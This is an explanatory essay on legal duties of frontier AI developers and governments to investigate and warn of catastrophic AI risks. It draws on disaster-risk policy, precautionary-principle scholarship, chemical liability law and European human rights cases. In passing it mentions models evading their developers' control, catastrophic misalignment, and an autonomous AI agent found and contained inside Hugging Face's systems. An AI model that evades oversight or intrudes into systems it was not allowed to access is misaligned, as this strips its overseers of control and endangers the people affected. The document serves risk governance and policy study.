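# Duties to Forecast, Assess and Warn of Catastrophic Risks from Advanced AI

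## What a warning duty is, and what disaster policy contributes

Duties to forecast, assess and warn are obligations to look for dangers before they cause harm and to tell the people who can act on them. Manufacturers must warn buyers about dangerous products, and governments run services that warn of storms and tsunamis. In the 2020s, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York began to impose such duties on companies that develop the most capable AI systems. These systems might contribute to a catastrophe, and their developers will usually be the first to know of the danger.

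A hypothetical developer is testing a model before release. Its testers ask people with some laboratory training to plan how to produce a dangerous virus, half with the model's help and half with a search engine. The group with the model does clearly better, but the trial is small, nobody made a virus, and the company's own biologists disagree about whether the plans would have worked. Several hundred employees already use the model. Must the company run a larger trial? Must it delay the release in the meantime, or stop its employees from using the model? It could tell a regulator, a public health agency, or rival developers who may be weeks from building something similar, or it could tell nobody until it is sure. If it tells an official, must the official do anything?

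### Which models, and which catastrophes

The company in this example has a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws tend to use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to its most strictly regulated class of such models.

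A catastrophic risk is a risk of exceptionally large harm from one event or chain of events. California's Act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would therefore exclude a hundred deaths caused by a model's bad medical advice.

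The EU uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The definition sets no casualty threshold and includes effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act nonetheless singles out much the same scenarios (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control) and adds harmful manipulation.

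Researchers who study global catastrophes use a much higher threshold. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual marker as the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, while acknowledging that the figure is arbitrary. COVID-19 killed about 0.1%, a hundredth of that. The lower threshold makes more sense for a legal duty, because any chain of events that kills millions will kill 50 people first.

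### Disaster risk and the Sendai Framework

Disaster risk reduction is the policy field that tries to prevent disasters and limit their damage, instead of only responding to them. It worked on warnings long before AI policy existed, and it starts from the idea that a hazard alone does not make a disaster. In the field's standard terms, as Stauffer and colleagues set them out, a hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people and assets where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability consists of the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make them susceptible to it.

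In August 2026, floods near the border between Nepal and China killed more than 1,400 people, according to Bloomberg's *Japan to launch natural disaster warning network across Asia*. The floodwater was the hazard, and the towns, border posts and hydropower plants in its path were the exposure. The same flood in an empty valley would not have been a disaster. Gaps in remote sensing and cellphone alerts made the people there more vulnerable.

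Suppose an AI model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants. That capability is the hazard. Plants that use the software and connect to the internet are exposed, and they are more vulnerable if their operators install fixes slowly or cannot switch to manual control. The developer can estimate the hazard from its own tests but knows much less about the plants, and the plants' operators know nothing about the model. Neither can work out the risk alone, which is a reason for a duty to share information even before anyone is certain of danger.

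The central agreement in disaster policy is the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030, which UN member states adopted in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015. It is not legally binding. Its four priorities are to understand disaster risk, strengthen the governance of that risk, invest in resilience, and prepare for an effective response and a recovery that leaves people safer than before. One of its seven global targets is to substantially increase people's access, by 2030, to risk information and to "multi-hazard" early warning systems, which cover several kinds of danger. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later set the more ambitious goal of covering everyone on Earth with early warning systems by the end of 2027.

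As of November 2026, 136 countries, or 70% of the total, report having a multi-hazard early warning system, according to UN News' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) counted 119 in March 2025, when only 43% of small island developing states had one. Countries with substantial to comprehensive systems have disaster mortality 6.1 times lower than countries with limited to moderate ones. Warnings probably account for only part of that gap, because countries that can afford good warning systems also tend to have sturdier buildings and better hospitals. The coverage figures are also self-reported by governments.

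The number of published disaster strategies is a poor measure of protection, which is another reason for caution about voluntary targets. The United Nations counted 57 countries with national disaster risk reduction strategies in 2015 and 129 in 2023. Meanwhile, the number of people affected by disasters per 100,000 rose from 1,187 in 2005–2014 to 2,032 in 2014–2023. Worse weather and better counting may explain part of the rise, so the strategies did not necessarily fail. A count of AI developers' published safety policies would be a similarly poor measure of protection.

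### The four parts of a warning system

WMO (2023) defines a multi-hazard early warning system as an integrated system that warns people of approaching hazardous weather or climate events and informs how governments, communities and individuals can act to limit the damage. A siren does not meet this definition if nobody knows how to respond to it. The usual account divides the system into four parts: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning, and capacity to respond. *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems* (2022), an earlier UN report in the same series, tracks progress on each part separately.

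All four worked in July 2025, when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. Scientists already knew that earthquakes there can send waves across the Pacific, and coastal authorities knew which of their shores were at risk. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued its first threat messages within 10 minutes. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people. In the Galápagos Islands, UN News reports, more than 2,300 people left high-risk areas hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived. Those hours were the lead time, the interval between a warning and the harm it warns of, and they were useful only because somebody had planned what to do with them.

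Disaster warning systems can use simple equipment. *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026) describes a woman in eastern Lima who climbs to her roof twice a day in the rainy season to measure the rain. In Rwanda's Karongi district, a tea farmer learned from women's cooperatives, text messages, local radio and loudspeakers that heavy rain would come within 48 hours. She reinforced her terraces, cleared the water channels and stored her dried leaves.

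A warning system needs all four of its parts, because each depends on the others. If each part works nine times in ten and failures are independent, the whole system works only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If one part never works, the system never works, however good the other three are.

The virus trial shows how this could happen with AI. Without some theory of how a model might help a person make a virus, nobody would have designed the trial. The capability would then go unnoticed. If the result stays with the company's safety team, the health agency won't know about it. Even if the agency gets the report, it can't act on it if it has no biologist who can read it and no power to delay a release.

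Disaster agencies partly remedy that last failure through anticipatory action. They agree on plans and funding in advance, then carry out the plans and release the money when a forecast reaches a set level, so they don't have to negotiate funding when a storm is two days away. UN News reports that such plans were activated 146 times across 54 countries in 2025, reaching 9.6 million people. The nearest equivalent in AI is the capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous capability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards.

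### How AI reached the UN's disaster office

The Sendai Framework covers natural, man-made and technological hazards, but the people who carry it out have mostly dealt with natural ones. AI came in largely through the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit in Geneva. Its co-director Max Stauffer raised the risks of emerging technologies at the field's main global meeting in May 2022, and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) then asked the institute for a study. That study, *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (UNDRR, 2023), argues that a global worst-case scenario is becoming more likely, with biotechnology and AI as major drivers, and that the Framework already covers both existential risk and technological hazards. It also sets out 30 strategies for governing the two technologies. The Framework's official mid-term review, in March 2023, refers to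 the study several times.

*Hazards with Escalation Potential*, which UNDRR published the same year, was more empirical. UNDRR and the International Science Council, a body that represents scientific organisations, keep a catalogue of 302 hazards. Stauffer and colleagues asked specialists which of these could escalate into a global catastrophe, and drew on 254 responses. All 26 respondents who gave a view on international armed conflict said that it could. On flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no. The ten hazards with the most agreement included deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, infrastructure disruption and harmful algal blooms. The method measures agreement among respondents, not the likelihood or severity of each hazard.

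AI could not appear in the top ten because the catalogue had no entry for it, an omission that respondents pointed out. Stauffer and colleagues then classed AI as a "transformative process" that can create or amplify other hazards and change who is exposed and how vulnerable they are. In the virus case, the model would amplify an existing hazard, engineered pandemics, by enabling more people to cause one.

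These two documents should not count as independent evidence. The Simon Institute wrote the first and paid for the literature review and survey behind the second, and the account of how AI entered the mid-term review also comes from the institute. Governments have been slower to take an interest. The institute searched the national reports submitted to the review and found almost none that mentioned technological risk. At the UN's high-level meeting on the review in 2023, India's representative, Pramod Kumar Mishra, asked whether the aim was to create a fear that AI could destroy the world or to encourage the technology. UNDRR (2026) featured AI prominently in its July newsletter, as a tool for improving warning systems.

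### Where the comparison with floods and earthquakes fails

Nobody makes a tsunami, so disaster policy gives most of the work to states, which warn their populations about dangers they did not create. A company chooses to build a frontier model and expects to profit from it, so there is a stronger case for placing the first duty on the company. In this respect, AI is more like dams and chemical plants than floods, and the UN catalogue does include 53 technological hazards.

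The company also holds most of the evidence. Seismometers in many countries will detect a large earthquake, but outsiders can assess an unreleased model only if the company gives them access or shares its results. A weather service loses nothing by forecasting a storm, whereas a developer that reports a dangerous test result may lose months of revenue and its lead over a rival. Speaking about the shortage of weather stations in Africa, Guterres said, "We cannot warn people about what we cannot see." The remedy there is mostly money for instruments, while for AI it is a right to examine the models, which a company can refuse to grant unless the law requires it.

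No one can calculate a rate for AI catastrophes from past events, because no such catastrophe has happened. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or greater at 1 in 6 per century, but that figure depends on knowledge of past eruptions. A tsunami centre can compare its past alerts with the waves that followed and adjust. An AI developer has no long series of earlier alarms from which to learn its false-alarm rate, and has to rely on tests, arguments about how harm might come about, and expert judgement. Stauffer and colleagues argue that present systems of risk governance suit events of known frequency and manageable severity.

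The most important difference between AI and natural hazards is that an AI developer can stop. Celeste Saulo, the head of WMO, said of the current El Niño that "we cannot stop" it and could only prevent many of its worst consequences. A flood warning helps people get out of the way, but a warning about an unreleased model can lead its developer to withhold it, so that nobody else has to act. Withholding a model becomes less effective over time. Nobody can reliably recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once the developer has published them or a thief has copied them, and a competitor may build an equivalent model anyway. Lead time is therefore more useful before release than after it, and a duty to warn that begins only at release misses the more useful period.

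### What a duty has to specify

The statement "Developers should warn of catastrophic risks" would not help the company with the virus trial, though almost anyone could agree with it. A duty needs six elements to guide anyone, or to let a court or regulator decide whether someone fell short.

| Element | Some possible answers in the virus case |
|---|---|
| Who bears it | The company, its executives, the testers who saw the result, the government |
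| To whom the bearer owes it | The state, potential victims, the wider public, other countries |
| What triggers it | A suspicion, one worrying test, a confirmed result, an actual incident |
| What it requires | Test again, report, restrict staff access, withhold the model |
| By what standard others judge it | Compliance with a fixed rule, reasonable effort, success in preventing harm |
| What follows a breach | A fine, liability to victims, an order to stop, bad publicity |

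The answers constrain one another. For instance, only a government can warn other countries with a state's authority, but it has nothing to pass on unless someone has first required the company to report. The bearer can also owe the duty to someone other than the person who receives the message. A company may have to report to a regulator for the sake of people who might die in an epidemic. The law must decide separately whether those people, or their families, can sue if the company fails to report.

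The standard affects how much a developer can fairly lose through bad luck. Due diligence, the usual middle course, requires reasonable effort to prevent harm, but not success. Under that standard, the company could run a careful trial, find nothing, release the model and still have done its duty if a disaster followed. It could also breach the duty by skipping the trial, even if no one was harmed.

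Measured against this list, the Sendai Framework supplies much content but little obligation. It gives states the main responsibility and describes what they should build, but a state that fails faces no penalty, and the Framework imposes nothing enforceable on companies. AI policy can borrow its design for a working system, but the binding force has to come from elsewhere.

Bad drafting does the most damage in the trigger. If the duty arises only from what a developer already knows, the easiest way to comply is not to investigate. The company in the example has a result to report because it chose to run the trial, and a competitor that never ran one would have nothing to disclose.

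## Whether an uncertain catastrophe can create a duty to investigate

A duty to report achieves little unless developers also have a duty to investigate. That second duty needs a justification, because nobody has shown that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe, and investigating costs money. The argument for it has four premises:

1. There is a credible chance that advanced AI will contribute to a catastrophe.
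2. Society cannot rely on learning from the first one.
3. Developers can find out about the danger sooner and more cheaply than anyone else.
4. Those who impose a risk on others owe them reasonable inquiry into it.

If all four hold, developers must investigate. Governments must make sure they do, because developers pay for the investigation while other people get most of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

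### How uncertain the risk is

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Forecasters have no past catastrophes and no precise model to calculate from, so they can offer only personal judgements. The first premise would therefore fail if it needed an agreed probability.

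A duty to investigate requires only a chance of catastrophe that is worth checking. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use the asteroid YR4 as an example. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further observations showed which. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, in the same category. The true risk may be zero, and research may show whether it is. That possibility is a reason to investigate, just as the uncertainty about YR4 was a reason to keep tracking it.

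The word "credible" still needs a minimum standard, or anyone with a frightening story could oblige a company to test for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, assumes that even a strict precautionary principle requires some scientific plausibility. For AI, a sensible minimum would be a description of how the model could lead to the harm, plus a test that could count against that description. This would exclude a worry that a model might kill people in some way nobody can describe. The virus trial qualifies because a result showing no benefit from the model would have been reassuring.

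### Whether society can learn as it goes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, because organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has performed well on less important ones. Many faults should therefore appear while they are still easy to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and limit damage, and to avoid restricting who can have powerful models. Their main precedent is the internet. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the lasting response was better software, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, with no need to restrict access to computers. Such defences also work regardless of where an attack comes from.

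This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't defeat the second premise. Slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker can use a new capability immediately. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the same two authors, acknowledges this. It also concedes that the internet's early years were painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down leading websites. Engineers can restore a website and fix the flaw, but the harm done in the first weeks of an engineered pandemic can't be undone.

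Smaller incidents may precede a catastrophe and teach people something, but only if someone finds out what happened. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The agent was running on OpenAI's models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* raises the question of how many similar events have gone unreported. Learning from incidents is no substitute for investigation, because it requires much the same work.

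Building resilience also requires information. A health agency deciding how urgently to tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders, for example, would want to know what current models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and they object mainly to stopping models, with little against examining them. They think early warning systems, transparency requirements, mandatory adverse event reporting and whistleblower protection will help whatever happens with AI. They also consider pre-release evaluations a relatively mild intervention, which could give defenders time to prepare.

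They do give a reason to widen the duty. They criticize safety research for concentrating on harmful capabilities when remarkably little is known about how attackers actually use AI. A developer that tested its model before release but never checked how people used it afterwards would be neglecting a large part of the problem.

### Who can find out most cheaply

In *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, a law article on untested chemicals, Albert Lin (2010) explains why manufacturers are usually the right people to investigate. They know their products best, have the most opportunities to study them, can use the results to improve the design, and can spread the cost among their customers. The same reasons apply to AI developers, who also control access to their unreleased models.

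However, the danger depends on more than the model. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are seeking biological weapons, and government laboratories may hold classified knowledge about what makes a pathogen dangerous. A government specialist might be able to settle the dispute among the company's biologists in the virus trial, but be forbidden to do so. Sometimes the victim has the best information, and Hugging Face was the first to announce the July break-in.

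The third premise therefore holds for a model's capabilities and behaviour, but not for who might misuse it or how well their targets are defended. The developer should investigate the model, and governments should contribute what they know about potential misusers and their targets' defences. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured tiered disclosure, with the detail each recipient gets depending on their security clearance and legal mandate. A developer has not failed in its duty if it misses something that only a classified source could have revealed.

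Developers also help keep outsiders ignorant. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have been told to redact their findings. A company may have good reasons to restrict access, but the more it does so, the more investigation it ought to do itself.

### What inquiry costs

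The fourth premise is familiar from everyday life. A builder should check for a gas pipe before digging, even if there probably isn't one. American product law has a similar rule. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of that law which Lin quotes, sellers are responsible for reasonable testing before they market a product and are treated as knowing whatever the testing would have revealed.

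Testing takes time as well as money. A developer that delays a release may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and the public goes without the model's benefits in the meantime. A model that can find flaws in hospital software, for example, can't help hospitals until it is released. A duty to test may also be unfair to developers in cases of misuse, where somebody else commits the crime. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions that burden toolmakers for what malicious users do.

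Requiring only reasonable inquiry answers much of this objection, because an inquiry whose burdens outweigh any benefit it could have is not reasonable. Developers can run some tests during training or while only a few people have access, so these tests need not cause delay. A rule that binds every competitor also removes most of the commercial disadvantage of caution, except against rivals in countries without the rule. The point about misuse is a good reason not to hold a developer responsible for every crime committed with its model. But a company that sells a powerful tool to millions of people can foresee that some will misuse it, so it is fair to expect the company to investigate what harm the tool could do.

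### Weak and strong precaution

Arguments for acting before the evidence is complete usually appeal to the precautionary principle, whose legal status is a matter of international law. Under the weak form of the principle, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form forbids an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, written by a group of scientists, officials and activists, moves toward the strong form by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

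Sunstein reports a finer classification by the legal scholar Richard Stewart, which the virus trial can illustrate.

| Version | Rule | In the virus case |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a serious harm does not rule out regulation | A regulator may demand a larger trial, although the first was inconclusive |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Release only a clearly weaker model |
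| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards unless the proponent shows there is no appreciable risk | Release with the strongest available filters |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the proponent shows there is no appreciable risk | Withhold the model until the company proves it safe |

Sunstein accepts the weak form but rejects the strong form because the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. If the company releases its model, a terrorist might use it to make a virus. If it withholds the model, researchers might miss a vaccine the model would have helped them find. The company cannot prove either choice is safe. Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems usable only because people consider some risks and overlook others. For example, they notice losses more than forgone gains, and they focus more on how terrible an outcome would be than on how likely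 it is.

Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof makes it clear to firms that they must research their risks. Drug regulation gives him some support, since American law keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has tested it, and many drugs still reach patients. But that system works because regulators have settled which trials to require and what counts as success. There is no comparable agreement on what would prove that a frontier model cannot contribute to a catastrophe, so for now a strong precautionary rule would either ban these models or be a formality.

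A duty to investigate doesn't depend on accepting strong precaution. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, also rejects strong precaution but wants regulators to consider the value of getting more information before a risky activity goes ahead.

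An example with invented figures shows that testing a model can be justified at a much lower risk than withholding it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A test costs $5 million and has an even chance of revealing the danger, which the developer would then remove. The test is worth paying for if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000,000. Withholding the model would certainly prevent the catastrophe but forgo $5 billion in benefits, so it is worthwhile only above 1 in 2,000. Two experts who put the risk at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 would disagree about withholding the model, yet both should want the test. If the loss were $1 billion, the figure in California's definition, the test would be worthwhile only above 1 in 100, and the second expert should no longer want it.

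The calculation assumes that the developer will act on the result. If no result would change anyone's decision, the test is a waste of money. A duty to investigate can also amount to a ban if a developer must wait for tests with no agreed end.

Lawmakers can make the opposite mistake by requiring evidence of danger before an investigation can begin. As Lin described American chemicals law in 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency could order tests on an existing chemical only after making a formal rule. To make the rule, it had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that production and exposure would be substantial. This could take two to ten years. The agency had required tests for fewer than 200 chemicals since 1979, when it knew of 62,000.

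### The developer that would rather not know

A company may suspect that its model is dangerous and decide not to check. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) showed how the courts encouraged chemical manufacturers to make this choice. Victims had to prove that a product could cause their illness, which took research that usually only the manufacturer could do. Most victims had no case if the manufacturer did no research, whereas a manufacturer that looked and found a hazard had produced evidence against itself. Even an exemplary testing programme did not reliably protect it from liability. Wagner called the two halves of the problem "immunity for ignorance" and "penalty for knowledge", and reported that over 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research.

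The first half may be less severe for AI. Cancer can appear decades after exposure, whereas a cyberattack may leave records that identify the model, and Wagner acknowledges that ignorance offers less protection when harm is immediate and easy to trace. The second half applies fully, because an email expressing concern or a bad test result can become evidence in court. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that, unless the law requires documentation, developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger. It quotes a lawyers' guide to writing company documents that minimise litigation risk, which gives an engineer's email to his supervisor about a design as an example of the problem. Regulation can also create this incentive if developers who get a bad test result must adopt expensive safeguards and those who run no test need not.

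Not all ignorance is blameworthy. Wagner separates uncertainty that reasonable research could have resolved from uncertainty that no practicable experiment could. Researchers would need about six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals. A developer could support a similar claim about a model's failure rate with some three million runs without a failure. That may be feasible, but the result would cover only the conditions the developer thought to simulate. It is harder to test whether a real terrorist would succeed with the model's help, because nobody can ethically run that experiment. Wilful ignorance means having a reason for suspicion and a practicable way to check, but declining to do so.

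One remedy is to hold companies liable for dangers they should have known about. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model will cause $1 billion of harm. A test that is certain to find the danger costs $5 million, and fixing it would cost another $50 million. Testing, plus the fix if it is needed, then costs $5.5 million on average. If the company is liable only for dangers it knows about, not testing costs it nothing. If it is also liable for dangers it should have discovered, not testing costs $10 million on average, so it will prefer to test. But if victims can prove their case only half the time, not testing costs $5 million on average, which is again less than the cost of testing.

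The standard also lets people sue only after someone is hurt because, as Lin notes, American courts don't treat failure to test as a wrong in itself. After a catastrophe, the company may be unable to pay. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI expects courts to consider whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, which would help little if the whole industry had neglected a danger. For chemicals, Lin proposes making failure to test a public nuisance, so that courts could order testing before anyone proves an injury.

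Mandatory tests stop companies from choosing to remain ignorant. American law already requires them for pesticides and medicines, and a regulator can enforce them before anyone is harmed. But a company may run every required test and still ignore a danger the tests don't cover. Even drug trials miss serious risks, as Lin observes, citing the litigation over the painkiller Vioxx.

Legal protection for good-faith reports can reduce the penalty for knowing about a risk, but it does not address companies that never investigate. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop suggested safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of disclosure, so that risks come to light early enough to act on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It recommends easy, anonymised reporting,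 but warns against granting blanket immunity in exchange for certification. Protection should therefore cover the act of reporting, and perhaps prevent the report from being used as proof of fault, but it should not cover a decision to release the model despite the reported risk.

The remedies work best together. Mandatory tests should cover the few dangers that everyone already recognises, and the ought-to-have-known standard should cover the rest. Narrow protection for reports would then reduce the downside of finding a danger.

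### Small developers and modified models

A company with ten employees cannot run the trials that a large laboratory can, and "reasonable" inquiry should take some account of that. But a small firm making a specialised biological model could create more danger than a large one making a general chatbot. The liability standard also gives a small firm less reason to test, because the firm cannot lose more than its assets. In the earlier example, a company with only $300 million in assets would lose at most $3 million on average by not testing, which is less than the $5.5 million cost of testing.

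A sensible duty would start with inexpensive screening and a review of published results for similar models, and require a full trial only if these gave cause for concern. Governments could pay for shared testing facilities. If a firm has specific reasons to suspect that its model has a catastrophic capability but cannot afford to check, its lack of money does not justify releasing the model.

Anyone, including another firm, can download the weights of an open-weight model and train it further. The original developer cannot foresee every use, and Narayanan and Kapoor rightly warn against making it responsible for risks in settings it could not have known about. But the developer can foresee that someone will try to remove the safeguards. It should test the model with the safeguards removed before publishing the weights, because it cannot reliably recall them later.

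The firm making the changes knows best what it has changed, so it should investigate how those changes affect the model's risks. A brief check may be enough if it trains the model to summarise hospital records, but if it trains the model on virology protocols, the original developer's reassuring results are no longer sufficient and the firm needs to test again. To do this well, it needs to know what the original developer tested and found. Many people who modify open models will be anonymous or beyond the reach of any regulator, which makes the tests before publication more important.

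## What international law requires of governments

Developers will rarely investigate risks as much as they should unless a government makes them, and the government may not want to. It may depend on the developers' taxes, or fear that caution will let another country take the lead. Only international law, or the country's own constitution, could oblige such a government to act.

International law consists mainly of treaties, which bind the states that join them, and custom, which binds all states. Custom comes from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers also cite expert drafts, UN declarations and the advisory opinions of international courts. These are not binding by themselves, but judges use them to interpret the binding rules.

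No treaty deals specifically with catastrophic risks from AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes closest, since its members must assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) object in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the convention does not address threats to human survival. A duty to look for such dangers would have to come from older law on the right to life, disasters and cross-border harm.

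### A rubbish tip and a mudslide

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 European states, protects the right to life. It forbids states to kill people unlawfully, and judges have long read it as also requiring states to protect people from other dangers. The leading case on dangerous activities is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2004.

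In the early 1970s, Istanbul began dumping household waste on an uninhabited slope in Ümraniye. A slum later grew up around the tip, with some homes fifty metres from the waste. In May 1991, experts appointed by a local court reported that the rotting waste gave off methane that could explode, and that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion. Within three weeks the report had reached the four councils concerned. The Prime Minister's Environment Office then urged the city to fix the problem. Three of the councils asked a court to set the report aside, but did not pursue the case. In 1992 Ümraniye's mayor tried to close the tip, but the city opposed the attempt.

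The methane exploded on 28 April 1993, and refuse buried about ten homes. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. A Turkish court gave two mayors suspended fines worth about €9.70.

The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. Authorities at several levels "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to people near the tip, and were obliged to take the measures needed to protect them. Turkey argued that the councils had disputed the expert report and that the report had never counted as evidence in Turkish law. The judges thought the dispute looked more like a conflict between authorities, or delaying tactics. They also refused to blame the residents for living there illegally, because the authorities had tolerated the slum, taxed its inhabitants and provided them with public services.

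The European Court of Human Rights case *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned a natural hazard. Mudslides threaten Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus, almost every year. In August 1999 one of them badly damaged the town's protective dam. Ten days later the Mountain Institute, the state agency that monitored such hazards, called for repairs and an early warning system. In January 2000 its acting director told the regional prime minister that rebuilding the dam seemed unfeasible. He wrote that observation posts to warn residents were now the only way to avoid casualties, and asked for a mandate and money to set them up. The institute repeated the request on 7 July, but apparently nobody acted on it.

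A mudslide hit the town on the night of 18 July. Khalimat Budayeva and her family escaped, then went home the next day because, she said, they saw no barrier or warning. A larger mudslide struck that afternoon and killed her husband. The official death toll was eight.

A Russian court rejected her claim for damages. It concluded that nobody could have predicted or stopped the mudslide, because the flow was 2,000 cubic metres per second and the dam could hold back only 500. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to protect residents and failing to investigate afterwards. Caucasian Knot's *European Court obliges Russia to pay for consequences of mudslide in Kabardino-Balkaria* (2008) reported that the judges awarded €85,000 in total and faulted the authorities for knowing of the danger without warning the town. A lookout with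 a siren could have given people time to leave, even if no dam could have held.

### What the authorities ought to have known

The two judgments set out a general duty and an emergency duty. The general duty is to control dangerous activities through laws and officials, from licensing to supervision, even if nobody has reported a particular danger. The emergency duty arises when the authorities know or ought to know of a real and immediate risk to life. They must then take reasonable practical steps within their powers, such as venting the gas, unless those steps would impose an impossible or disproportionate burden.

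Under the "ought to know" standard, a state cannot escape responsibility by leaving reports unread. In the Istanbul case, the judges thought the departments in charge of the rubbish tip must have known about the danger of methane, particularly since Turkey had specific regulations on it. A law that makes AI developers report dangerous test results has a similar effect, because it puts the government on notice. Ignorance would be a poor defence for a government that avoided receiving such reports if its own experts had been describing the danger for years.

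"Immediate" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. The explosion came almost two years after the experts' report, yet the European Court of Human Rights considered the danger immediate because it already existed and could only grow while the tip operated unchanged. By that reasoning, a model already in use could pose an immediate risk even if nobody expected an attack that month, though it would be much harder to bring a model not yet trained within the test.

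The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide discretion over priorities and spending, but it explained in the mudslide case that they have less discretion over man-made dangers than over the weather. Frontier AI is man-made. Telling people about a danger does not always fulfil a government's duty. In the Istanbul case, the court said that informing residents would not have been enough without practical measures to reduce the risk.

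Suppose the company with the virus trial sends its result to the health ministry. The ministry could not ignore the report just because the company's biologists disagree. But the methane report described a well-understood process at a particular site, while this trial leaves it unclear whether the danger is real, so a court might well find that the ministry did not yet have to stop the model. The ministry should still find out more. Druzin and colleagues note that in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the Strasbourg court found a violation of the right to private and family life because Romania had not seriously evaluated certain industrial risks or informed the public. Of these cases, it is the closest to a duty to assess a danger before anyone has confirmed it.

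### A disaster treaty in the making

The International Law Commission, a group of experts elected by the UN General Assembly, drafts proposed rules of international law. Article 9 of its *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) would require every state to take appropriate measures, including legislation, to reduce the risk of disasters. It lists risk assessments, the collection and sharing of information about risks and past losses, and early warning systems. The Sendai Framework recommends much the same measures, but Article 9 words them as obligations, using "shall".

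The draft defines a disaster by its effects, such as widespread loss of life that seriously disrupts society, so an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help could qualify. Marie Aronsson-Storrier, in *Beyond early warning systems*, goes further and argues that no disaster is "natural", because disasters are largely produced by society. On that view, there is little reason to limit disaster law to floods and earthquakes.

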